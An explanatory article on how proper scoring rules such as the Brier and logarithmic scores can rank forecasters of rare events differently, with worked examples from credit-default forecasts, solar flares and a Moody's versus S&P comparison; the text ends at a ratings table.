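# Comparing forecasters of rare events when scoring rules disagree, from credit ratings to AI risk

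## What a proper scoring rule measures, and how two of them can disagree

A probability forecaster is a person, agency or model that states probabilities for yes-or-no events, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, a company will default on its debts this year, or an earthquake will strike a district this month. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the outcome into a number, and the average of those numbers over many events is the forecaster's overall score. Here every score is a penalty, so lower is better. Rare events make forecasters harder to compare because reputable scoring rules can rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders, and a record with only a few occurrences may not support any ranking.

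Suppose an event has a true probability of 1 percent. Anna says 0.1 percent and Ben says 2.5 percent. Anna is closer in percentage points, missing by 0.9 to Ben's 1.5. But Ben is closer in ratio terms, because his forecast is two and a half times the true probability and hers is only a tenth of it.

Two scoring rules are common. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The table shows both penalties for each outcome. "Expected excess" is how much a forecaster's expected penalty exceeds that of someone who states the true probability of 1 percent.

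| | Anna (0.1%) | Ben (2.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, event happens | 0.998001 | 0.950625 |
| Brier, no event | 0.000001 | 0.000625 |
| Brier, expected excess | 0.000081 | 0.000225 |
| Logarithmic, event happens | 6.9078 | 3.6889 |
| Logarithmic, no event | 0.0010 | 0.0253 |
| Logarithmic, expected excess | 0.0141 | 0.0060 |

Anna wins under the Brier score and Ben under the logarithmic score, but they split this way only when scores are averaged over many events. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel 2007) points out that the common rules all rank forecasters in the same order on a single event with two possible outcomes, once the outcome is known. Here, Ben did better if the event happens and Anna did better if it does not. Ben's advantage when the event happens offsets Anna's smaller advantage in about 76 cases in which it does not under the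 Brier score, and in about 132 under the logarithmic score. An event with a 1 percent chance fails to happen 99 times, on average, for each time it happens, which is enough for Anna to win under the Brier score but not under the logarithmic score.

### Propriety

Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when she states the probability she believes. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) give an example in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. A forecaster who believes 60 percent expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 if she states 60 percent and 0.2425 if she states 65 percent. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, stating 65 percent would lower her expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, so that rule is improper. It would be useless for rare events, because anyone who believed in a 1 percent chance would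 do best by stating zero.

The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Let p be the probability she believes and x the one she announces. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

She cannot change p(1 − p), and (x − p)² is smallest when x = p. For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x), which is also smallest at x = p, the only point where its slope is zero.

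The table reports excess penalties because even perfect probabilities have an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), not zero. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) makes this point against a common reading of the score. For a 1 percent event, this unavoidable part is 0.0099, and Anna's error adds less than 1 percent to it. The unavoidable part of the logarithmic score is 0.0560, and her error adds a quarter of that amount.

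Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not game. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that existing systems tempted them into "hedging", or forecasting something other than what they thought would occur. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with first stating the idea of propriety clearly, in 1956. Leonard Savage's 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities gave a general method for constructing proper scoring rules.

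Any smooth bowl-shaped curve over the interval from 0 to 1 yields a proper scoring rule. The penalty is the gap, measured at the outcome (0 or 1), between the curve and its tangent at the stated probability. The curve x² yields the Brier score, and x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) yields the logarithmic score. Because so many rules are proper, propriety alone cannot settle which one to use. It guarantees that no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true probability, but it does not determine which of two wrong probabilities scores better.

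### Differences and ratios

A small error counts more when the curve bends more sharply at the true probability. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives the bend as 2 everywhere for the Brier score and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the logarithmic score, which is 4 at 50 percent and about 101 at 1 percent. A forecaster who says 50.9 percent for a fair coin has the same Brier excess as Anna, 0.000081, because both missed by 0.9 points. Under the logarithmic score, Anna's excess is almost ninety times the coin forecaster's.

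When the probabilities are small, the logarithmic excess is very nearly

p(r − 1 − ln r), where r = x/p

is the ratio of the stated to the true probability. Anna's r is 0.1 and Ben's is 2.5, which gives 0.0140 and 0.0058, close to the exact values. Being ten times too low costs about as much as being 3.7 times too high. MacKay describes a proper rule, meant for paying an earthquake forecaster, for which this formula is exact: she forfeits a share x of her pay whatever happens, and a further −ln x if the earthquake comes.

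The Brier score is not sensitive to ratios in this way, which has odd results near zero. A third forecaster, who says the event is impossible, has a Brier excess of 0.0001, less than half of Ben's. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) state more generally, in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, that for any event less likely than not, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice the true probability. Under the logarithmic score, the third forecaster's expected penalty is infinite, because the event he ruled out could happen.

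The logarithmic score can penalise errors of equal size differently. A forecast of 1.9 percent ties with Anna's under the Brier score, but its logarithmic excess is 0.0026, compared with her 0.0141. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that when two forecasts have equal errors in opposite directions, the logarithmic score always favours the more uncertain one, which is nearer to even odds. He also proves that a somewhat larger error towards uncertainty can still score better than a smaller one towards confidence, provided both errors are smaller than the event's probability. Ben's error of 1.5 points is larger than the event's 1 percent probability, so the reversal in his case rests on the direct calculation.

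*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) argues for the logarithmic rule, which heavily penalizes errors in small probabilities, in fields such as extreme weather, where users need to tell very unlikely events from somewhat unlikely ones. The argument seems persuasive when a tenfold error would change what people do. The objection is that one confident mistake can ruin an otherwise good record, and a single forecast of zero for something that then happens brings an infinite penalty that no other forecasts can offset.

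A common remedy is to put a floor under the probability before taking the logarithm, but *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that a floor of 0.001 makes the score improper. Someone who believes an event has a 1 in 2,000 chance gets the same capped penalty if it happens whether she reports that chance or zero, and a slightly smaller penalty for reporting zero if it doesn't. The floor therefore removes the incentive to be honest about the rarest events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a proper rule that gives the most weight to probabilities near zero, but it needs the true probabilities as an input, so it can't be used for most forecasts about the world.

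The two standard scores also disagree on real forecasts. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten members of the public who had answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events. One person, who tended to give extreme probabilities and was sometimes wrong, therefore ranked third by the Brier score but last by the logarithmic score. The person with the best logarithmic score ranked fourth by the Brier score. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.15, where 1 would mean they were identical.

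Ten people is a small group, and other data look different. Bickel compared the rules on the exam answers of 1,030 Stanford students, who gave a probability to each of four possible answers, and found a rank correlation of 0.991 between total scores. Stanford graded that exam with the logarithmic rule, which gave students a reason to avoid probabilities near zero and may explain part of the agreement. The choice of rule probably matters little in many settings, but it does matter when some forecasters give probabilities very close to 0 or 1, as nearly all of them do for rare events.

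### Calibration and the base rate

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives probability p happen in a share p of cases. For example, it rains on 30 percent of the days when she gives a 30 percent chance of rain. Calibration is too weak a test to replace a scoring rule, although anyone can check it by counting.

In a worked example in Brier's paper, a forecaster gave probabilities of rain on ten occasions, and it rained on three of them. The base rate, the share of cases in which the event happens, was 30 percent. Someone who said 30 percent every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have told the user nothing about which occasions were more likely to be rainy. Her Brier score would have been 0.21, worse than the actual forecaster's score of about 0.095. (Brier printed 0.42 and 0.19, twice the figures here, because he added up the squared errors for both "rain"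 and "no rain".) Brier concluded that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are.

MacKay sets out the algebra behind this. If forecasts are grouped by stated probability and f is the base rate, the average Brier penalty equals f(1 − f), minus a term for how far the groups' actual frequencies differ from f, plus a term for how far each group's stated probability differs from its actual frequency. Calibration makes the last term zero but doesn't determine the middle one. For the constant forecaster, both terms are zero and the penalty is f(1 − f). Calibrated forecasters can thus differ widely in how well they separate one case from another, which statisticians call refinement.

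When events are rare, f(1 − f) is tiny, so raw Brier scores look far better than they are. At a base rate of 1 percent, the constant forecaster scores 0.0099, and someone who always says "never" scores 0.0100. Both scores look excellent next to the 0.25 that someone gets by always saying 50 percent, but neither requires any knowledge of individual cases. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from sets of events with different frequencies. A Brier score on rare events is meaningful only when compared with another forecaster's score on the same events.

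### Three questions to keep apart

"Who is the better forecaster?" can mean several things, and the evidence that settles one of them may leave the others open.

Once we choose a scoring rule, there is a definite answer to whether Anna or Ben is the better forecaster in expectation. We can compute it here only because the example stipulates the true probability, which nobody knows for real events. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and conclude that the rule has to fit how people will use the forecasts.

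Being better under every proper rule is a much stronger requirement, but a forecaster can sometimes meet it. Had Ben said 0.5 percent, Anna could not have beaten him under any proper rule, because both forecasts would have been too low and his would have been nearer the truth. When two forecasters err on opposite sides of the truth, some proper rules favour one and some favour the other. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) cites the more general result that a forecaster who knows everything another knows, and more, comes out ahead under every proper rule if both make ideal use of what they know. The paper adds that real forecasts are hardly ever ideal. Being at least as good under every proper rule is called forecast dominance, and checking for it means looking at the different thresholds at which users would act.

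Even a record of a thousand events may not contain enough information to show which forecaster is better. Suppose Anna and Ben forecast a thousand independent events, each with a true chance of 1 percent. Anna wins under both scores if seven or fewer happen, and Ben wins under both if fourteen or more happen. The chances of these results are roughly 22 percent and 13 percent, and only luck determines which occurs. The scores disagree if eight to twelve events happen, which has a chance of about 57 percent. With only a hundred events, there is a 37 percent chance that none happens, and Anna then wins under every proper rule that gives the two forecasts different scores.

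Even when events are common, it takes many questions to distinguish skill from luck. MacKay calculates that a forecaster who says 60 percent for events whose true probability is 50 percent still has a 16 percent chance of beating the true probabilities over 100 questions, and about a 2 percent chance over 400. MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup tournament, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002. He thinks the margin would need to be ten times as large for anyone to be almost certain that the best forecaster had won, and he attributes his win to luck.

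## Four well-calibrated forecasters of a 2 percent event

Anna and Ben both misjudged the true probability, but proper scoring rules can also disagree about forecasters who are perfectly calibrated. *Comparing the accuracy of default predictions in the rating industry* (Krämer and Güttler, 2003) gives an example in which four forecasters assess the same borrowers, 2 percent of whom default. The table shows what share of the borrowers each forecaster puts at each probability of default.

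| Stated probability | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 25% | 20% |
| 1% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 25% |
| 1.5% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 55% |
| 4.5% | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0 |

Calibration means that borrowers default, on average, at the rates forecast. Of 1,000 borrowers, C gives 250 a 0.5 percent chance of default, 500 a 1.5 percent chance and 250 a 4.5 percent chance. On average, 1.25, 7.5 and 11.25 borrowers in these groups default, a total of 20. A's forecasts are just as well calibrated, but a lender can't use them to decide which borrowers to avoid.

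### Refinement

DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, describe a way to order calibrated forecasters without choosing a scoring rule. C is at least as refined as B if someone who sees only C's forecasts could imitate B's by adding random noise. The imitation must put the same share of borrowers at each probability as B does, and it must still be calibrated. In symbols, let c(x) and b(y) be the shares of borrowers that C puts at x and B puts at y. There must be chances h(y|x) of replacing forecast x with forecast y such that, for every y,

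Σₓ h(y|x) c(x) = b(y) and Σₓ h(y|x) x c(x) = y b(y).

We can imitate B's forecasts using C's. We label everyone C puts at 0.5 percent, and a random half of those C puts at 1.5 percent, as 1 percent. Each group is a quarter of all borrowers, so their combined default rate is 1 percent. The remaining borrowers are a quarter of the total at 1.5 percent and a quarter at 4.5 percent, so we label them 3 percent, their combined default rate. The new labels are calibrated and have the same distribution as B's forecasts.

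A similar procedure works for D. Take everyone D puts at 0.5 or 1 percent, plus a random one-eleventh of those D puts at 3 percent. These are 20, 25 and 5 percent of all borrowers, and their combined default rate is

(0.20 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 3) / 0.50 = 1 percent.

The other half of the borrowers all come from D's 3 percent group and keep that label. C and D are therefore both more refined than B. All three are more refined than A, since anyone can imitate A by ignoring the forecasts and saying 2 percent.

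C and D, however, cannot imitate each other. Mixing groups of borrowers averages their default rates, so D's forecasts, which stop at 3 percent, cannot be mixed to give a 4.5 percent group. C's forecasts cannot be mixed to give D's either, because C's 0.5 percent group is too small. D's 0.5 percent group contains 20 percent of all borrowers, and they would all have to come from C's 0.5 percent group, because C's other groups default more often. That would leave only 5 percent of all borrowers at 0.5 percent. But D's 1 percent group contains 25 percent of all borrowers, and at least half of them, or 12.5 percent of all borrowers, would have to come from that remainder to bring the average down to 1 percent.

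DeGroot and Fienberg say that, roughly, a more refined forecaster spreads her probabilities further towards 0 and 1. C puts more borrowers than D at both ends of the scale, but she is not more refined than D, because she gives half of the borrowers the same 1.5 percent probability and D has no group that large in the middle.

A less refined forecaster can still be useful. DeGroot and Fienberg show that B's forecasts could add information to C's, because B and C may know different things about the same borrower. To find out whether they do, we would need to know which forecasts B and C each gave for each borrower, and the table doesn't include that.

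### What the forecasts are worth to a lender

Suppose a lender loses 100 when a borrower defaults, and can insure against the loss for 1.50. The insurance is worth buying when the probability of default is above 1.5 percent. This break-even probability is the lender's action threshold, which equals the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents.

With C's forecasts, this lender leaves the 0.5 percent group uninsured, at an expected loss of 0.50 per borrower. The 1.5 percent group costs 1.50 per borrower whether she insures it or not. She insures the 4.5 percent group, also for 1.50. Her average spending per borrower is

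0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 1.50 = 1.250.

With D's forecasts, she leaves the 0.5 and 1 percent groups uninsured and insures the 3 percent group, which costs

0.20 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.55 × 1.50 = 1.175.

So D is better for her. But if insurance costs 3.00, her threshold is 3 percent and C is better. With C, she insures only the 4.5 percent group and spends 1.625 on average. D never states a probability above 3 percent, so insurance never saves her money, and she spends 2.000 on average, the same as with A's forecasts or no forecasts. The table gives average spending at several thresholds.

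| Action threshold | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.900 |
| 1.5% | 1.500 | 1.250 | 1.250 | 1.175 |
| 2% | 2.000 | 1.500 | 1.375 | 1.450 |
| 3% | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.625 | 2.000 |
| 4% | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.875 | 2.000 |

D is better than C only for thresholds between 1.125 and 1.75 percent. For a threshold of t percent between 1 and 3, spending with D is 0.35 + 0.55t. Spending with C is 0.125 + 0.75t for t between 1 and 1.5, and 0.875 + 0.25t for t between 1.5 and 3. D's largest advantage is 0.075, at a threshold of 1.5 percent, and C's is 0.375, at 3 percent. Below 0.5 percent and above 4.5 percent, C and D are equally good, because the lender insures everyone or no one.

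DeGroot and Fienberg prove that one calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another exactly when, for every probability t on the scale, her forecasts fall short of t by at least as much on average, with forecasts above t counted as a shortfall of zero. A lender with threshold t saves this average shortfall compared with insuring everyone, so a more refined forecaster never costs any user more than a less refined one. Neither C nor D is more refined than the other, because D's average shortfall is larger at 1.5 percent (0.325 against 0.250) and C's is larger at 3 percent (1.375 against 1.000).

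C scores best under both standard scoring rules, followed by D, B and A. In that order, their Brier scores are 0.019375, 0.019475, 0.0195 and 0.0196, and their logarithmic scores are 0.0927, 0.0944, 0.0954 and 0.0980. If the lender with the 1.5 percent threshold chose a forecaster by these scores alone, she would pick C and spend about 6 percent more than she needs to.

### Scoring rules as averages over thresholds

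The scores and the lender's spending are closely connected. Set the loss to 1, so that the precaution costs θ, and compare a user who follows forecast x with someone who knows the outcome in advance. The user's avoidable cost, S_θ(x, y), takes one of these values:

- θ if x > θ and the event doesn't happen (y = 0), because she paid for a precaution she didn't need;
- 1 − θ if x ≤ θ and the event happens (y = 1), because she suffered a loss of 1 that she could have prevented for θ;
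- 0 otherwise.

Apart from some technical conditions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted total of these costs over all thresholds:

S(x, y) = ∫₀¹ S_θ(x, y) w(θ) dθ, with w(θ) ≥ 0.

If every interval of thresholds gets some weight, the rule is strictly proper, meaning that only the honest forecast earns the best expected score. Ehm and colleagues trace this representation to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill and to Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), and extend it to forecasts of averages and quantiles. The representation is equivalent to Savage's construction from a bowl-shaped curve, where the weight w(θ) is how sharply the curve bends at θ. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof and explains how the two forms are related.

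The Brier score weights every threshold equally, with w(θ) = 2. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of x incurs a penalty at every threshold below x, and the total penalty is ∫₀ˣ 2θ dθ = x². If the event happens, the total is ∫ₓ¹ 2(1 − θ) dθ = (1 − x)². The logarithmic score has w(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), and when the event happens the total is ∫ₓ¹ dθ/θ = −ln x.

Anna said 0.1 percent and Ben said 2.5 percent, so only users with thresholds between those numbers would act differently on their forecasts. A formula in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2022) implies that the lower of two forecasts has the better expected score if the true probability is below the weighted average of the thresholds between them. Under the Brier score, this average is the midpoint, 1.3 percent. Under the logarithmic score, which gives more weight to low thresholds,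 it is 0.75 percent. The true probability of 1 percent lies between the two averages, so Anna wins under the Brier score and Ben wins under the logarithmic score.

The choice of weighting matters less for C and D. With the Brier score's equal weights, C's advantages, added up over all the thresholds at which she is better, total about 22 times D's. With the logarithmic score's weights, they total about 11 times D's. C therefore scores better under both rules, but D is still better for users with certain thresholds.

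The formula also shows that little of a score on rare events depends on the choice of forecaster. About 94 percent of C's Brier score and about 67 percent of her logarithmic score come from thresholds above 4.5 percent, where no one following any of the four forecasters would take a precaution. This is one reason the four Brier scores differ only in the fourth decimal place.

### Dominance and the Murphy diagram

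If C's average loss were at or below D's at every threshold, no choice of weights could make her total higher than D's, and she would dominate D. We can therefore establish dominance by comparing forecasters at each threshold, without checking the infinitely many scoring rules.

Ehm and colleagues call a plot of these comparisons a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy. The horizontal axis shows the threshold and the vertical axis shows each forecaster's average value of S_θ. At a threshold of 1.5 percent, C's average is 0.0122 and D's is 0.01145. These are the lender's spending figures divided by 100, less the small amount that even someone who knew the outcomes would spend on insurance. The curves coincide up to 0.5 percent. C's is lower from 0.5 to 1.125 percent, D's is lower from 1.125 to 1.75 percent, and C's is lower again from 1.75 to 4.5 percent, where the curves meet.

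When two forecasters' curves cross, some proper scoring rule will reverse any ranking of the two. We can construct one by putting nearly all the weight on an interval where the overall loser has the lower curve, and a little weight everywhere else to keep the rule strictly proper. In this example, a rule would rank D above C if it gave 23 times as much weight to thresholds between 1.125 and 1.75 percent as to all others. Krämer and Güttler reach the same general conclusion from the convex functions that generate proper rules. But the existence of such a rule isn't a strong argument against C, because the rule might suit hardly anyone. The argument for D is that some lenders may really have a threshold of about 1.5 percent.

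Dominance occurs in practice. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from four institutions for 2016 and 2017. The forecasts of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration dominated those of the Korean Space Weather Agency, so the choice between those two on that record does not depend on the scoring rule. The Korean forecasts had a better Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But their logarithmic score was infinite, because they had given zero probability to an outcome that then occurred, while Dublin's was 0.587. Since the two scores rank the Korean and Dublin forecasts in opposite orders, their curves must cross.

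These comparisons can concern a forecaster's expected performance or her past record. Schervish distinguishes the question of who has forecast better from that of who will forecast better, and warns that a method suited to one may not suit the other. We can calculate C and D's expected curves because the example stipulates the default rates. On a real record, the curves are averages over a limited number of outcomes. Krämer (2006), in *Evaluating probability forecasts in terms of refinement and strictly proper scoring rules*, gives an easily checked condition for one forecaster to have beaten another on such a record under every strictly proper rule, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that the better forecaster will win again.

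### Forecasters who are not calibrated

Refinement, as defined above, applies only to calibrated forecasters. For them, it is equivalent to dominance. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (Krüger and Ziegel, 2019) shows this in a more general setting. Spreading out forecasts is good in this case, because a calibrated forecaster can do so only if she knows something about the individual cases.

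Without calibration, the spread in forecasts may be just noise. A forecaster could toss a coin for each borrower and say 1 percent for heads and 3 percent for tails. His forecasts would have the same distribution as B's, but 2 percent of the borrowers in each of his groups would default. A lender with a 1.5 percent threshold would spend an average of 1.75 per borrower if she followed him, compared with 1.50 with A and 1.25 with B. His Brier score would be 0.0197, which is worse than A's. A dominates him even though A gives every borrower the same forecast.

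Krüger and Ziegel derive a formula that separates these effects at each threshold. Apart from a constant factor, one term measures how much the forecasts exceed the threshold on average, and the other corrects for how far the forecasts above it are from the actual frequencies. At 1.5 percent, the first term is 0.75 for both B and the coin-tosser. The correction is zero for B and −0.50 for the coin-tosser. The lender therefore saves 0.75 with B's forecasts and 0.25 with the coin-tosser's, compared with never buying insurance.

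Conversely, an uncalibrated forecaster can have better information than his stated forecasts show. Suppose someone has C's information but halves all her probabilities, and so says 0.25, 0.75 or 2.25 percent. A lender with a 1 percent threshold who takes him at his word spends 1.125 per borrower, more than with A's uninformative forecasts. If the lender knows about the halving, she can double his numbers and spend only 0.875, as she would with C. We should therefore say whether we are judging the forecasts as stated or the information behind them. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that every strictly proper score, like the Brier score, splits into a part for calibration and a part for refinement. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the split to events with more than two outcomes.

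In practice, the lender would have to discover the halving from past defaults, which takes a long record when defaults are rare. Among 1,000 borrowers, C's lowest group has 250 members and an average of 1.25 defaults. If defaults are independent, the group has a 29 percent chance of having none, and the lender would then have very little evidence for correcting its probability.

### A reversal in real forecasts

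Besides ranking ten individuals, Merkle and Steyvers tested whether a crowd's average forecast beats its individual members under different proper scoring rules. The questions were again about world events, such as changes of leadership and new conflicts between countries. They compared each of the 624 people who had answered at least eight questions with the crowd's average forecast on the questions that person had chosen.

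Under the Brier score, the crowd average beat 519 of the 624 people, or 83 percent. This is the "wisdom of crowds" effect. Merkle and Steyvers also used a strictly proper rule that puts most of its weight on low thresholds, with w(θ) proportional to θ^(−0.6)(1 − θ)^2.45. Under this rule, the crowd average beat only 333, or 53 percent, and the effect almost disappeared.

In these data, an event usually meant a change from the status quo. The crowd average was good at predicting when things would stay the same, but it gave low probabilities to some changes that happened. Individuals predicted change more often, which worsened their Brier scores but helped them avoid the heavy penalties under the other rule.

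This shows that two strictly proper rules can support very different conclusions from the same forecasts. But the crowd average beat just over 80 percent of people under the logarithmic score, the Brier score and other rules that treat high and low probabilities symmetrically. Merkle and Steyvers don't claim that their alternative is the most sensible rule, and they point out that it hardly distinguishes between forecasts above about 70 percent. Their confidence intervals, 80 to 86 percent and 49 to 57 percent, are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the 624 people were independent, although many had answered the same questions.

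### Three answers to crossing curves

In 2007, Bickel observed that there was relatively little guidance on which proper scoring rule to use. Three prominent answers since then have been to weight thresholds according to the decision at hand, to use the logarithmic score, or to publish the whole curve without ranking the forecasters.

#### Weighting thresholds by the decision

This answer is most convincing when there is one user with known costs. The lender with the 1.5 percent threshold should use D, the lender with the 3 percent threshold should use C, and neither needs to consider the average over all thresholds.

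A lender who is unsure of her threshold can average over the plausible range. If she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2 percent, D saves her 0.0125 per borrower on average. If the range is 1 to 3 percent, C saves her 0.106. The choice between forecasters thus depends on how high the range extends. For rare events, small changes in the estimated costs can matter a lot. Merkle and Steyvers suggest choosing a typical threshold first and then deciding how tightly to concentrate the weight around it. In their data, the second choice made little difference when the typical threshold was between 20 and 80 percent, but it could matter more outside that range, where thresholds for rare events often lie.

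The Australian Bureau of Meteorology applied this approach to thunderstorm forecasts from the summer of 2022–23. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, found that over tropical waters, whether the Bureau's meteorologists or its automated system did better depended on the user's threshold. Over most of the tropics, the meteorologists raised the chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30 percent whenever the chance of rain exceeded 34 percent, so that a thunderstorm icon would appear in the public forecast. This edit can change the decisions of people with thresholds below 30 percent but not of those with higher ones. A single score would not show this difference between users. A newer automated system, tested on the same summer, generally did better than both.

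The cost-loss model is hard to apply to many forecasts because they have many users, who may not know their own costs. It also assumes a single precaution that prevents the whole loss, whereas a bank can adjust its interest rate in small steps and so in effect has many thresholds. And a rule that scores forecasts at only one threshold gives forecasters little reason to be careful. If only the 1.5 percent threshold counts, someone who believes the chance is 2 percent can say 90 percent without any penalty.

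#### Using the logarithmic score

One could also choose the logarithmic score on principle, without reference to a particular user. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including it in evaluations, partly because it is the only strictly proper rule that is local, meaning that the penalty depends only on the probability given to what happened. The paper also shows that the score ranks forecasts the same way when one measures the forecast quantity on a different scale.

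Neither reason is very strong for yes-or-no events. A forecaster who gives a 2 percent probability to default also gives 98 percent to no default, so every scoring rule can be written in terms of the probability she gave to what happened. The Brier penalty, for example, is the square of one minus that probability. So locality distinguishes the logarithmic score from other scoring rules only when there are at least three possible outcomes.

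The argument from likelihood is better. If outcomes are independent, adding logarithmic penalties is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities a forecaster gave to the observed outcomes. The difference between two forecasters' totals therefore measures how strongly the record favours one set of probabilities over the other. C's expected penalty per borrower is 0.0017 lower than D's. After 1,000 borrowers, the probability she gave to the observed outcomes will typically be about five and a half times the probability D gave. The typical ratio reaches 100 after about 2,700 borrowers, with 54 defaults.

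But the lender with the 1.5 percent threshold is still better off with D. The logarithmic score is itself a choice of weights. It gives thresholds from 0.1 to 1 percent about as much weight as thresholds from 1 to 10 percent, while the Brier score gives the higher range ten times as much. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who rejected the logarithmic score because it implies that small differences between small probabilities are very serious. His objection seems right for a user who would ignore any risk below 1 percent, but not for someone deciding whether to insure against a disaster.

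#### Publishing the whole curve

The remaining answer is to publish the Murphy diagram and let users compare the forecasters at their own thresholds. Each lender can then see whether C or D is better for her and by how much, without revealing her costs or accepting someone else's weights.

With a real record, however, the curves may cross by chance even though B dominates A. At a threshold of 2.5 percent, B should save the lender money by telling her to insure the 3 percent group. Suppose 500 of 1,000 borrowers are in that group and defaults are independent. Insuring the group pays off only if at least 13 of its members default. The expected number is 15, but there is a 26 percent chance of 12 or fewer, in which case A's curve would be lower than B's at this threshold. A reader who took the diagram literally would wrongly conclude that neither forecaster dominates the other.

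Ehm and colleagues therefore plot the difference between two curves with 95 percent confidence bands. These bands apply to each threshold separately, so a reader who scans the whole diagram for crossings still has a good chance of finding a spurious one. Checking the results repeatedly also raises the risk of a false alarm. Henzi and Ziegel show in a simulation that common tests of forecast superiority can give false alarms up to 15 percent of the time, rather than the intended 5 percent, if the evaluator may stop whenever the results look convincing.

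One proposed test is based on betting. The evaluator starts with one unit of money and bets on each event against the hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as a rival. If the hypothesis is true, the evaluator's money isn't expected to grow, so reaching 20 units counts as evidence against it at the 5 percent level, whenever the betting stops. Being valid at any stopping time makes the test less likely to detect a real difference, although in the paper that proposed it, the test led to the same conclusions as the standard tests in a study of rainfall forecasts.

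Publishing the curve also doesn't work when someone has to choose a single winner, as in a tournament with a prize. The organiser then needs to fix the weights before seeing the results. Merkle and Steyvers note that proper rules encourage forecasters to be honest but constrain whoever chooses the rule much less. An organiser who had already seen C and D's curves could make either one win by choosing a suitable strictly proper rule.

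## Moody's against Standard & Poor's on 1,927 borrowers

Krämer and Güttler used the fictional forecasters C and D to introduce a comparison of two real ones, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). These rating agencies give companies letter grades for creditworthiness. Krämer and Güttler collected 1,927 borrowers from 54 countries, mostly American industrial firms and financial institutions, that had a grade from both agencies at the end of 1998. By the end of 2002, 209 of them had defaulted. The 2003 working paper contains some numerical errors, so the scores below come from the revised version, *On Comparing the Accuracy of Default Predictions in the Rating Industry* (2008), except where noted.

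Both agencies graded the same borrowers, which makes the comparison fair in one important respect. But it is only partly about rare events, because a default rate of 10.8 percent over four years is not very low. Defaults were rare only in the top grades, and more than nine in ten defaulters were rated BB or below on both agencies' scales.

### From letter grades to probabilities

Neither agency says that a grade stands for a particular probability of default, and both accept that an AA borrower is more likely to default in a recession than in a boom. S&P assesses only the probability of default, while Moody's also considers how much creditors would lose in a default (Güttler 2004, *Using a Bootstrap Approach to Rate the Raters*).

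Krämer and Güttler therefore had to choose the probabilities themselves. They ignored the finer divisions within grades, such as A+ and A−, and tried three methods:

- the agency's own long-run default rate for the grade, averaged over 30 four-year periods for Moody's and 18 for S&P;
- the grade's default rate in the sample, averaged across the two agencies;
- the grade's default rate in the sample, calculated separately for each agency.

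The table shows the number of defaults in each grade and the resulting probabilities, in percent. "C" covers every grade below B.

| Grade | Moody's defaults | Moody's rate | Moody's long-run | S&P defaults | S&P rate | S&P long-run | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA / Aaa | 0 of 42 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 of 55 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| AA / Aa | 0 of 279 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 of 270 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
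| A | 2 of 505 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 3 of 539 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| BBB / Baa | 13 of 515 | 2.52 | 1.69 | 16 of 507 | 3.16 | 2.58 | 2.84 |
| BB / Ba | 32 of 209 | 15.31 | 8.76 | 46 of 239 | 19.25 | 11.69 | 17.41 |
| B | 105 of 294 | 35.71 | 27.04 | 127 of 296 | 42.91 | 27.83 | 39.32 |
| C | 57 of 83 | 68.67 | 55.05 | 17 of 21 | 80.95 | 51.25 | 71.15 |

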